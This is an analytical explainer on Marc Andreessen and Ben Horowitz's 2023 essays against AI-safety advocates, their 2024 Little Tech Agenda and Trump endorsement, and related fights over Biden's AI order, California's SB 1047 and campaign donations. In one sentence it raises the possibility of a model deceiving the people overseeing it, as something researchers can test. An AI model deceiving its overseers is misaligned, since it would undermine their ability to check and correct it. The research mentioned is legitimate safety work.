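# Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's 2024 endorsement of Trump and the Little Tech Agenda

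## The firm and Andreessen's 2023 essays against AI safety advocates

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are American technology investors who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, in 2009. In July 2024 they published the Little Tech Agenda, a political programme for startups, and endorsed Donald Trump for president. For about a year before that, they had argued publicly against people who considered artificial intelligence dangerous and wanted governments to restrict it, mostly through two essays Andreessen published in 2023.

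Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded Netscape, which sold a successor. Horowitz also worked at Netscape and later ran Opsware, a software company the two had started together. In Versolexis' *Marc Andreessen*, an interview transcript, the host of the 20VC podcast says their firm manages over $90 billion.

A venture capital firm raises money from pension funds, universities and rich people to buy shares in young companies. Most of those companies return little, but a few return enormous sums. The firm customarily keeps a yearly fee of about 2% of the fund and about 20% of the profit. A $1 billion fund that grows to $3 billion would pay the firm around $400 million on top of its fees. A law that stops a startup from releasing its product, or makes release much more expensive, cuts into that profit. Cryptocurrency law also affects a16z's profit, because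 the firm buys digital tokens, and a token's legal status determines who may sell it and where. a16z states in the fine print under its web posts that, as a token holder, it acts in its own financial interest.

### Licences and regulatory capture

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, told a Senate hearing that the government should consider licensing the most capable AI models. Under AI licensing, a developer needs government permission before building or releasing certain models, roughly as a drug company needs approval before selling a drug. Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* that other executives later called for regulation too, and a senator introduced a bill to create a federal agency for AI.

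Industries rarely ask for this, and Andreessen attributed it to regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. He had already used the phrase in a16z's *How ‘Regulatory Capture’ Benefits Incumbents… and Hurts Consumers* (2014), where he applied it to Utah's attempt to ban Zenefits, a startup in which his firm had invested.

Complying with regulation costs a small company nearly as much as a large one. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of it on the licence, while a startup with $5 million in the bank could not apply. The large company may then favour the rule despite the cost, because it would have fewer rivals. Andreessen, who sat on the board of Meta, one of the biggest companies, said on a podcast in July 2023 that big companies wanted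 "a government-protected cartel" and hoped to shut out both startups and open-source AI (models anyone may download and modify). Confino asked a16z which big companies he meant, and a spokesperson declined to give examples.

The strength of the complaint depends on when a licence would be required. Altman had suggested a capability threshold, which would have exempted most startups at first. A low or falling threshold would justify Andreessen's fear, but he does not discuss thresholds in the essay he wrote that summer.

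### "Why AI Will Save the World"

a16z published that essay, nearly 7,000 words long, on its website on 6 June 2023. Andreessen wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, as he put it in the interview that Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, described.

Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) divides supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", terms taken from the economics of alcohol prohibition. The Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). The bootleggers are chief executives who stand to make more money if regulation shields their companies from competition. In his account, the Baptists supply the moral cause for rules that the bootleggers write. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed to restrain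 banks that were "too big to fail". He says the same banks grew much larger afterward.

Andreessen then stretches the bootlegger category to include university researchers, think tanks and the whole AI safety profession, arguing that anyone who draws a salary or a grant to "foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen offered as evidence and found a Stanford project whose researchers had reported many benefits of AI alongside some causes for concern. Jacobs also argued that if pay discredits a speaker, it discredits Andreessen too, because he invests in AI companies and gets richer as AI succeeds.

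To his credit, Andreessen grants that impugning motives is not enough, and he goes through the feared harms one at a time.

Andreessen gives two replies to the fear that AI will kill everyone. He first calls the idea a category error, because AI is mathematics and code, is not alive, and has no more goals than a toaster. This is the weakest passage in the essay. A chess program is not alive either, and it still picks the moves that lead to checkmate. Safety researchers worry about software that selects actions towards an outcome, which it can do without being alive. His second reply is better. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. Nobody can test extinction itself by experiment, but researchers can test parts of the argument, such as whether a model will deceive the people overseeing it. Andreessen soon moves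 on to calling the AI risk movement an apocalyptic "cult".

Andreessen next addresses the fear that AI will ruin society with hateful or false output. Drawing on the fights over social media moderation, he argues that once a system for restricting speech exists, governments and activists keep demanding that it cover more, and that the same people now want to control what AI may generate. He treats all this as a matter of "AI alignment", an odd use of the term, since to most researchers it means the technical problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend.

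Andreessen gives the textbook answer on jobs, which is that it is a fallacy to think there is a fixed amount of work to share between people and machines. He argues that machines raise productivity and lower prices, which leaves buyers with money to spend on other things, and that this spending creates new work. Wages also rise, because employers compete for workers who now produce more. If AI replaced all existing human labour, he continues, prices would fall to nearly zero and the cycle would start again at a higher level. That last step is doubtful, because the older argument relies on people still being better than machines, or at least relatively cheaper, at something that someone will pay a living wage for.

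Andreessen dismisses the concern about inequality on the ground that the owner of a technology profits most by selling it to everybody, as Tesla did in moving from an expensive sports car to cheaper models. This argument addresses who gets to use AI, but not the power its owners could have over users. Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* objects that people will come to depend on AI because it is so useful, and that this dependence would give its owners influence.

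Andreessen accepts only one of the listed harms, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He proposes enforcing existing laws, since hacking and bioterrorism are already crimes, and using AI for defence. He thinks a ban is hopeless because the ingredients are math and code, which are already everywhere. He then adds a danger that he ranks above all the others, that China wins "global AI dominance" and the West does not.

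The essay ends with a plan that follows from these arguments. Under this plan, large AI companies should build as fast as they can, without government protection from rivals. Startups should be free to compete with them, also without government help, and open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. Governments should work with companies on AI for defence, and the West should beat China in AI.

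### The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

In October, Andreessen widened the argument from AI to technology in general with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). It has about 5,200 words, most of them in short lines that begin "We believe". Andreessen's central argument is that economies grow through more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology can keep growth going because populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited. He writes that "everything good is downstream of growth".

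In Andreessen's account, market prices carry information that no central planner could gather, and competition forces sellers to improve or leave. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. Nordhaus's estimate describes how producers and customers split a gain, so it cannot show that a technology does no harm to people outside the sale, which is the kind of harm the safety argument is about.

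In a section near the end headed "The Enemy", Andreessen describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology and lists the names it has gone by, including "existential risk" (the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse), "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management" and "trust and safety", the usual name for departments that handle abuse on online platforms. He also lists the precautionary principle, by which he means the demand that a technology be proved harmless before it is used. He counts regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels as enemies as well.

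Andreessen says that the enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". That is hard to reconcile with the rest of his writing. A little further on, he describes the people "captured" by these ideas as suffering from resentment, bitterness and rage. Four months earlier, he had said that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers".

### Is slowing AI a form of murder?

Andreessen's claim about delay drew the most anger. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that letting people die by preventing the development of AI that could have saved them "is a form of murder".

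If AI speeds up the search for cures, a year's delay does mean that some people die who would have lived. But the conclusion holds only if a delay loses more lives than it saves by making a catastrophe less likely. If L is the number of lives lost to the delay, N is the number of people a catastrophe would kill, and p is the amount by which the delay reduces the chance of catastrophe, then delay saves lives on average whenever p × N is greater than L.

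Suppose, using invented numbers, that a year's delay would lead to 1 million deaths and that the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people. The delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of catastrophe by more than 1 million divided by 8 billion, which is 0.0125 percentage points, or one in 8,000. About 60 million people die worldwide each year. Even if AI would have prevented all of those deaths during the year of delay, the required reduction would still be only 0.75 percentage points.

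None of this proves that anyone should slow AI down. Nobody has measured how much a year's delay would improve safety. It might not improve it at all, and could reduce it if a more reckless developer took the lead. Andreessen plainly thinks a delay wouldn't make AI safer, since in June 2023 he called killer AI a superstition and Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk. His charge that slowing AI is a form of murder therefore depends on his argument that AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. Anyone who thinks there is even a small chance of catastrophe, and that a delay would reduce it, has no reason to accept the charge.

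He defended the line soon afterwards in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, where Pethokoukis, a friendly interviewer, called it "an obvious truth" and asked him to make the case. Andreessen invoked the French economist Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the seen and the unseen. He said that millions of people die each year from the smoke of wood and other fuels burned at home because the world never rolled out modern energy, and that nobody counts those deaths against the opponents of nuclear power. By the same reasoning, the loss of medical advances that AI would have brought should be counted too. The principle is good, but the expected deaths from a future catastrophe are also unseen, and he leaves them out.

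### Replies, and whether he has changed his mind

Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and asked about the lives that AI might end. The first question exposes a gap in Andreessen's argument, because a restriction on the largest general models need not affect a program that reads X-rays. Meyer allowed that some critics of AI are as extreme as Andreessen, but complained that Andreessen "lays waste to everything" in between, including ideas like risk management that could steer technology without stopping it.

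Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) made a similar argument. It said he would have had a powerful case that slowing innovation is riskier than innovation if he had left out the list of enemies. The list made him seem to reject things his own institutions practise, since a16z has a written code of ethics and Meta employs a large trust and safety staff. The article also suggested, charitably, that the quotation marks around the terms signal decent concepts taken too far. That may be right, but Andreessen never says how far is too far. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) pointed out that early investors in AI stood to gain the most from what he was promoting.

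Gary Marcus, a founder of two AI companies and a frequent critic of the industry, also called himself a techno-optimist. *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism* (Jones, 2023) quoted his reply that optimism meant working to address the risks, "not casting those who recognize those risks as the enemy". Jones also noted that Altman, on stage a day after the manifesto appeared, said much the same as Andreessen on several points but caused far less outcry.

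Pethokoukis found nothing in the manifesto to disagree with, and thought that much of the scorn for its economics came from journalists who knew little about the subject. Andreessen told him that Democrats of the Clinton and Gore years would have found most of it conventional, which is true of the passages on trade, productivity and wages. The economics blogger Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto with a couple of reservations in *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, published on his blog Noahpinion.

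Andreessen's more recent statements show no change in his position. On 1 January 2026 the firm reissued Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast about the essay. That June, in Malice and Andreessen's *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (2026), he still argued that the common fears of technology come from misunderstanding how innovation creates opportunity. In Andreessen and Girishankar's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), whose title uses the slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, he attributed many of the biggest barriers to progress to institutions, including regulation. His standing had changed by then, because he was a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, as CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* (2026), the announcement of the same interview, notes.

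### Horowitz's announcement of December 2023

In the manifesto, Andreessen called techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". But two months later, on 14 December 2023, Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that a16z would "for the first time" support political candidates. He described the firm as "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would back any candidate who favoured "an optimistic technology-enabled future" and oppose any who wanted to "choke off important technologies".

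Horowitz's reason was again regulatory capture. He argued that Big Tech already had its people in Washington and wanted to preserve its monopolies, so startups needed a voice of their own. He wanted AI rules to cover how systems behave, not "math, FLOPs, methods of R&D". FLOPs, or floating-point operations, are a measure of the arithmetic used to train a model. Six weeks earlier, President Biden had signed an executive order that required developers to report training runs above a set number of FLOPs. Horowitz also wanted "clear regulation" of cryptocurrency to remove bad actors, and he thought that current safety rules in medicine risked harming far more people than they saved.

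Critics read the announcement as serving investors' interests. According to Tech Policy Press' *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism*, the project amounts to keeping taxes on venture capital profits and regulation of its portfolios as low as possible. Horowitz doesn't mention tax in his text, so that part of the criticism is inference. The claim about regulation is more accurate, although he did ask for some. The firm has continued to explain itself in the terms of the June essay. In *The Precautionary Empire*, a16z presents its political programme as the answer to a coalition of Baptists and bootleggers.

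Horowitz named no party or candidate. His single issue included several separate ones, since a politician might be friendly to cryptocurrency and strict on AI, or the reverse, and he did not say which would count for more. He said that "every penny" the firm gave would go towards helping like-minded candidates and opposing the others.

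## The Little Tech Agenda and the endorsement of Trump, July 2024

Seven months later, the founders gave their single issue a name and a programme in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), published on 5 July. They define Little Tech as technology startups, as opposed to established "Big Tech" companies, and call bad government policy the biggest threat to Little Tech. On 16 July they announced on their podcast that they were backing Donald Trump against Joe Biden.

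### What the agenda asks for

Andreessen and Horowitz argue that America led the twentieth century because its technology, economy and armed forces strengthened one another, and that startups always led in technology. Their examples run from Edison and Ford to SpaceX and Tesla. A startup has no brand, few customers and little money, and it competes with established companies, once startups themselves, that have all three and can also "wire the government" against it. They repeat Andreessen's charge of regulatory capture and add that it makes the whole economy stagnate. As evidence, they point out that US productivity grows more slowly now than before the 1970s, despite the computer and the Internet.

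Growth has slowed, but the slowdown began about fifty years ago and affected most rich countries, so hostility to startups in the Biden years can't explain it. Karpf (2024), in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense*, asks why decades of slow growth became a problem only once venture capitalists started worrying about their portfolios.

The founders then make six complaints about the federal government:

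- Regulators use investigations, prosecutions and threats to hobble new industries such as blockchain, the shared digital ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run.
- Regulators are getting a green light to do the same to AI.
- Regulators press banks to cut off startups and founders they disfavour.
- Regulators stop big companies from buying startups.
- Defence and intelligence agencies favour large established suppliers.
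- The government proposes to tax unrealized capital gains, which are increases in the value of things people still own.

The complaint about acquisitions is somewhat at odds with the manifesto's opposition to Big Tech. A venture capital firm gets its money out when a startup lists on the stock market or is sold, often to Google, Meta or Microsoft. Blocking a sale costs the investors money but may also preserve a competitor. Andreessen and Horowitz could answer that fewer people would fund startups if they could not sell them. That is probably right, but they don't make that argument in the manifesto.

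Andreessen and Horowitz want looser rules in health care, education and housing; factories rebuilt around automation and AI; new companies in the defence industry; more nuclear power; more high-skilled immigration; and government help for American technology companies abroad.

Only one sentence in all this is about AI regulation, and none mentions licensing, although Andreessen had spent much of 2023 attacking licensing. The detailed case against licences and safety mandates is in the podcast and the firm's other statements.

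Under the agenda, the firm supports politicians who support Little Tech, opposes those who oppose it, and works with the undecided, "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues". This rule is easy enough to apply to a few hundred members of Congress, but harder to apply in a presidential election, where there are two major candidates and each has positions on many other issues.

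### The case for Trump

Horowitz and Andreessen (2024) endorsed Trump in *Trump Vs. Biden*, a 90-minute episode released on 16 July, three days after a gunman tried to kill him. "For Little Tech, we think Donald Trump is actually the right choice," Horowitz said. Hetzner's *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, the fullest report of the episode, groups their reasons under tax, AI and crypto. According to Fortune (2024), the two men planned to give Trump's campaign their own money, not the firm's.

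Andreessen called the Biden Treasury's proposed minimum tax on the wealthy "the final straw". It would have required people worth more than $100 million to pay at least 25% a year on their income, including unrealized gains. A founder who owned 40% of a startup valued at $500 million would have a stake worth $200 million on paper, nearly all of it gain, and would owe about $50 million without having the cash. The founder would have to sell shares to pay, and sell more whenever the valuation rose. Andreessen said nobody would start a company on these terms when Google pays well in cash, and that venture capital would end. He also expected the $100 million threshold to fall over time.

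The Treasury's proposal addressed the cash problem, however. People with less than a fifth of their wealth in tradeable assets could leave private holdings out of the yearly calculation and pay an extra charge when they sold. A founder whose fortune was one private company would usually have qualified. The tax would still have made success less profitable, and private companies are hard to value, but the claim that venture capital "just ends" is much too strong. The tax also had to pass Congress, and Republicans controlled the House.

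On crypto, they accused the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, of "going outside the law" by suing companies case by case instead of writing rules they could follow. They also objected to Biden's veto of a measure, supported by some leading Senate Democrats, that would have made it easier for banks to hold customers' crypto. Hetzner notes that the founders did not mention that the SEC grew stricter after the exchange FTX collapsed in a criminal fraud, or that venture capital firms had helped set off the run that destroyed Silicon Valley Bank. The complaint about unclear rules still has some merit, since a company can't easily comply with a standard it learns about in court.

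Trump's campaign had also promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. Andreessen and Horowitz had recently spent three hours at dinner with Trump at his New Jersey golf club. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* reproduces transcript passages in which Andreessen reads out this promise and says they "confirmed all this" with Trump. Horowitz recalled Trump saying that AI was very scary but that America had to win, because a Chinese victory would be worse, and thought this simple view more correct than the White House's complicated one.

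Trump was not obviously the better candidate on every item in their agenda. As Axios' *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump* points out, a Google founder had protested his first-term immigration policies, and his new running mate, J.D. Vance, had praised Lina Khan, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for her efforts against Big Tech. Khan was the regulator most closely associated with blocking acquisitions. The podcast did not address Vance. On immigration, however, Trump had said in June that foreign graduates of American colleges should get green cards.

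Andreessen later gave a longer account of his change of party, in which AI and crypto became factors only late. In an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded after the election, he described an unspoken "Deal" of the 1990s: entrepreneurs built companies, got rich and gave the money away, and Democrats and the press admired them for it. He had backed every Democratic nominee from Bill Clinton to Hillary Clinton except in 2012, when he made a "brief detour" to Mitt Romney. He said the Deal began to break down in 2013, when young employees pressed social media companies to restrict hate speech and misinformation, a complaint the Little Tech Agenda does not mention.

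### Biden's executive order

Andreessen said on the podcast that the order would create "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the cartel of oil-exporting states. Horowitz had told Axios (2024) in February that parts of the order, including its approach to open-source software, were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture".

The order, dated 30 October 2023, required any company training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to report to the Commerce Department. According to an article by Elizabeth Lopatto of The Verge, reproduced by Bored Reading, the company had to hand over its plans for the model, its measures to protect the model from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to get dangerous behaviour out of it. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. The order also directed agencies to study the risks and benefits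 of models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download, to promote competition in AI, and to start a scheme to give researchers computing power they could not afford.

The order required no licence and, unlike OPEC, did not limit production. A company that filed its reports could train and release what it liked. The founders had more reason to worry about what might come next, because a government that collects test results may later want to act on them. The Revolving Door Project records that Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025.

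In their most alarming story, Andreessen said they had warned officials in Washington that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its applications, could mean banning kinds of mathematics. He said the officials replied, "verbatim", that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era, that this research had vanished, and that they would "classify any area of math" that seemed to lead somewhere bad. In the milder version he gave the New York Times the following January, which Mind Matters quotes, the officials said they would do it for maths or AI "if we need to". The two versions can't both be verbatim. The US government did classify a great deal of nuclear weapons research, so an official might well have brought it up, but nothing in the order classified any mathematics.

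### "Two or three big companies"

Andreessen added to the account after the election, telling the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials expected AI to come down to two or three companies, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*. He repeated this to the journalist Bari Weiss in The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. TechCrunch (2024) reported his claim to Weiss that officials had told him "don't fund AI startups", and noted that nobody knew whom he had met or how they would remember the conversation. On the July podcast, the founders had named three people they saw in Washington (the White House chief of staff Jeff Zients, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan and the commerce secretary Gina Raimondo), but had not attributed the remark to any of them.

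Weiss put the story to Sam Altman, whose company would presumably have been one of the two or three. Altman said he had been in rooms with the administration and other companies but had never heard of anything like such a plan, TechCrunch reported. In the same interview, he said he wanted regulation only for new and untested work at the frontier, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. His denial is only weak evidence against the story, since he attended different meetings and had an interest in the answer. When the story resurfaced in March 2026, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, responded "True", according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), but this adds no evidence because Sacks had not served under Biden.

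Andreessen probably did not invent the meeting after the fact, because much of the complaint is already in the July podcast. Horowitz's version there is more modest. He said the White House thought it knew "that only a few companies will be able to field big models". That sounds like a forecast that many people in the industry were making in early 2024, because training costs were rising so fast. An official who warned against investing in startups on that basis would have been giving bad investment advice. Andreessen understood the message as a plan for the government to limit the market to three companies, which would be a cartel. The order's sections on competition fit the forecast better.

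### Regulating uses and regulating development

The firm proposes that government punish harmful uses of AI and leave its development alone, because a general model has no single purpose. The same model can draft a phishing email or tutor a child, and its developer can't foresee which. Andreessen had argued in 2023 that existing law already covers crimes committed with AI. Horowitz compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars because somebody might build one that went 500 miles an hour and nobody could control. Once things happen that need regulation, he said, "then we should regulate them". *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (Casado, 2023) had made a related case to the Senate on the firm's behalf, arguing that people were predicting doom with little or no data and that this would lead to misguided rules.

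This approach works well for fraud, discrimination or a bad medical chatbot, because the harm comes in many small cases that courts can deal with and lawmakers can learn from. America did treat cars that way, passing its main federal car safety law in 1966, when about 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads. Those deaths were terrible, but they did not prevent the country from responding with a law. The approach fails where one use could do irreversible damage on a huge scale, such as starting an epidemic, because there may be no second case to learn from, and the threat of prison does not deter someone who expects to die or never to be found. A developer also cannot recall a model once people have downloaded the weights. Casado's point about data supports the order as much as it counts against it, since red-team reports are data.

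By July 2024 federal agencies were already mostly regulating uses of AI. Karpf notes that the FTC had warned companies not to mislead customers about what their chatbots could do, and Lopatto notes that the consumer finance regulator had told lenders who use AI that they must still give people a proper reason for refusing credit. Both agencies were applying existing law to particular uses, which is what Andreessen and Horowitz say they want.

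### SB 1047 and the size of a startup

California came closer than Washington to regulating AI development. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut down models in their control, and hire outside auditors. The state attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to take reasonable care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

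a16z lobbied hard against it. Wiener accused the firm and Y Combinator, another startup investor, of spreading the falsehood that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. Early drafts did make it perjury to lie to the state in a safety certificate, which legislators later took out. The bill's supporters had other grievances. A passage that the Astral Codex Ten Scene Wiki's *Andreessen Horowitz* collects accuses the firm of a smear campaign, and complains that Fortune did not mention a16z's stake in the startup of Fei-Fei Li, a prominent Stanford researcher who opposed the bill in its pages.

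The thresholds allow a rough check of whether these rules would have crushed startups. If a good AI chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, about right for the cheaper end of the market in 2024, then 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million.

| Rule | Threshold | Approximate computing cost at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, general models | 10^26 operations | $140 million |
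| Biden's order, models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10^23 operations | $140,000 |
| SB 1047, new models | 10^26 operations and over $100 million | $140 million |
| SB 1047, modified versions of covered models | 3 × 10^25 operations and over $10 million | $42 million |

A startup with $5 million to spend on computing would reach less than 4% of the general threshold. A small company could easily cross the threshold for biology models, and at least one did. EvolutionaryScale released a protein model in June 2024 that had used about ten times that amount of computing. The order required the company to report to the government, which meant some paperwork but was hardly ruinous. So the claim that these rules would directly crush small companies is wrong for nearly all of them.

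Some of the firm's answers were good. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, wrote to Wiener that the thresholds were arbitrary and could shift, and the firm said that some of its startups already had $100 million to spend on training. The cost of training frontier models was rising, so more companies would have crossed the threshold. From 2027 a state agency could also have changed the computing threshold, but it could not have removed the $100 million floor, which legislators had added after the first draft. The firm's fear of that first draft was reasonable, because it also covered cheaper models that performed as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024.

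Its best argument concerns open models. Most AI startups don't train large models, and many build on one that a rich company gives away, such as Meta's Llama. Under SB 1047, Meta could have been held responsible for what someone else did with a modified copy, unless that person had spent more than $10 million on the changes. Meta might then have stopped giving away its largest models, which would have hurt startups that the bill didn't cover. Nobody knows how likely that was. The bill required reasonable care and did not make developers liable for everything, but a cautious legal department might not have trusted that standard to protect the company.

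Andreessen also defends open models on security grounds. In *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event* (Cowen, 2024), he argues that it is very hard to make software secure without open source, contrary to the older instinct to hide the code. Outsiders can find and fix a flaw in code they can read, but they can't read a neural network's weights in the same way, so the comparison with open-source software is limited. However, in a letter to Biden after the order, Andreessen, Horowitz and others claimed that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of not knowing how a model reaches its conclusions. That was false, as Martin Casado, a general partner at a16z, later admitted. In *The State of American AI Policy*, Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025) still maintain that policymakers wrongly equated open source with nuclear risk.

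The fight over SB 1047 counted against the theory of regulatory capture, which implies that big companies should want safety rules because the rules protect them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. Anthropic, a younger but very well-funded AI company, gave it lukewarm approval after amendments. Elon Musk backed it, as Brice (2024) notes in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, though it would have covered his company xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He shared a16z's view that rules should look at how people deploy a system, but he also objected that the bill ignored smaller models, which might be just as dangerous, and a law that met this objection would cover many more startups.

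### Whose agenda is it?

Karpf thinks the talk of innovation is a cover for a16z's financial interests. The firm holds crypto, so it wants crypto left alone. It holds AI startups, so it wants a hands-off policy on AI, and it wants government contracts for the companies it owns. He adds that a16z opposes Big Tech only where Big Tech competes with its portfolio. It is hard to find an item in the agenda that would cost the firm money, though the founders could fairly reply that an interested party may still be right and that somebody has to speak for startups in Washington. Y Combinator, which also claims to speak for Little Tech, campaigned for tougher competition law against the dominant platforms. Andreessen and Horowitz leave this out, though it would seem an obvious demand for startups to make.

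The firm's links with large companies are a further reason to doubt the label. Andreessen sat on Meta's board, and a16z had invested in OpenAI, whose leaders were asking for more regulation, as Axios noted. TechCrunch also listed xAI, Mistral and Character.AI among the firm's AI holdings. Neowin's *Microsoft and A16z offer policy ideas for AI startups* describes a joint policy statement that the two founders signed with Microsoft's leaders in November 2024, on how large and small companies could work together. In its 2025 advice to the government, a16z wrote that all the recent cutting-edge AI products had come from startups and not from "Big Tech incumbents", which is true only if OpenAI, with billions of dollars from Microsoft, counts as a startup. The OpenAI stake does help the founders' case in one respect, because if licensing would enrich OpenAI, they were opposing a policy that would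 raise the value of one of their own investments. Many of their other investments, though, stood to gain from their position.

Other critics objected to what the endorsement set aside. A blogger who recommended Lopatto's article, *The moral bankruptcy of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, accused the pair of giving more weight to crypto rules and capital gains than to mass deportations, military police in American cities and possible threats to contraception. Hetzner mentioned Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election. The founders had said openly in advance that they would ignore other issues, but a donor to a president helps bring about the whole presidency. The omission is odd even on their own terms, because startups and their investors depend on courts, contracts and orderly transfers of power at least as much as on the tax code.

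Techdirt argues, less flatteringly, that the founders endorsed Trump because they wanted access. On the podcast they complained at length that Biden would not see them and that the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, had ignored at least half a dozen requests for a meeting. Trump gave them dinner, and his daughter Ivanka brought her children to Horowitz's house. Access was an open aim, since "The Little Tech Agenda" itself complains that startups "do not show up" in Washington as big companies do. But people who believe a policy will ruin them naturally want to talk to whoever makes it, so Techdirt goes too far in saying that policy played no part. Personal ties clearly mattered too, at least to Horowitz, who promised money to Kamala Harris, a friend of his family, after she replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate.

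## The founders' and the firm's donations in the 2024 elections

By the time Horowitz announced in December 2023 that a16z would start backing candidates, the firm had given $19 million to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main political fund. By the end of 2024, it had given Fairshake and two affiliated groups about $70 million. The founders' personal gifts in support of Trump, which drew far more attention, totaled just under $8 million.

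### Campaign committees, super PACs and donors of record

In 2024 a person could give a federal candidate's campaign committee up to $3,300 for each election, with the primary and the general election counting separately, and companies could give nothing. Party committees have higher limits, so a candidate and a party often ask a rich donor for one large cheque and split it between the campaign, the national party and the state parties.

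A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums, including from companies, and spend without limit. It can buy advertisements for or against a candidate but may not give the candidate money or coordinate its spending with the campaign. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

Fairshake's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2024) lists $25 million from AH Capital Management, a16z's legal name, on 30 May 2024, followed by $12.5 million each from Horowitz and Andreessen on the same day. The three entries add up to $50 million, but the subtotal on that page is $25 million because the founders' entries are "memo items", which show how the committee attributes the firm's gift to its owners.

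The firm's crypto arm, a16z crypto, complained in *Contributing to the Fairshake PAC* that the FEC's databases wrongly show the memo items as additional personal gifts. It said that as of August 2024 the founders themselves had given Fairshake nothing. Follow the Crypto's *FairShake*, a page that tracks the PAC's donors from federal data, lists the founders rather than the firm. Either method gives the right total if used alone.

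The firm is right about the accounting, but the economic difference may be small, because the filing attributes half the gift to each of two men, and a16z crypto itself says that memo items show who owns a company.

### Personal gifts for Trump and Harris

When the founders endorsed Trump in July 2024, they had not yet decided which group to donate to. They later chose Right for America, a super PAC that Trump's allies had formed that January. Sergio Gor, who had founded a publishing company with Donald Trump Jr., reportedly led the group, according to *Right for America* (2024), a profile by the fact-checkers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center.

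Andreessen and Horowitz each gave the group $2.5 million, as Bloomberg's *Silicon Valley’s Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* reported from the October filings. Andreessen gave another $844,600, the legal maximum, to Trump's campaign and the Republican Party. The group's main backers were Isaac Perlmutter, the former chairman of Marvel Entertainment, and his wife Laura, who had given it $25 million by then.

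*Money in Politics Roundup*, a Brennan Center review of campaign money (Massoglia, 2025), reports that the founders gave Right for America $7 million over the whole election cycle. The database LittleSis lists $4.5 million from Andreessen, which leaves $2.5 million from Horowitz, the same as in the October filing. So Andreessen must have given another $2 million after September, the last month that filing covered. Including donations to the campaign and the party, he gave about $5.3 million to elect Trump, and the two men together gave about $7.8 million.

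Horowitz then donated in support of Harris as well. On 4 October he told his staff in an email, which Axios published in full, that he and his wife Felicia would make a "significant donation to entities who support the Harris Walz campaign". He gave friendship as the reason, saying that the couple had known Harris for more than ten years and that she had helped with events at his house in the firm's early days.

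Horowitz did not commit the firm to supporting Harris. He wrote that his conversations with her and her team had encouraged him, but that a16z would not change its position because they had not yet said what their technology policy would be. He still called the Biden administration "exceptionally destructive" on technology, especially on crypto and AI.

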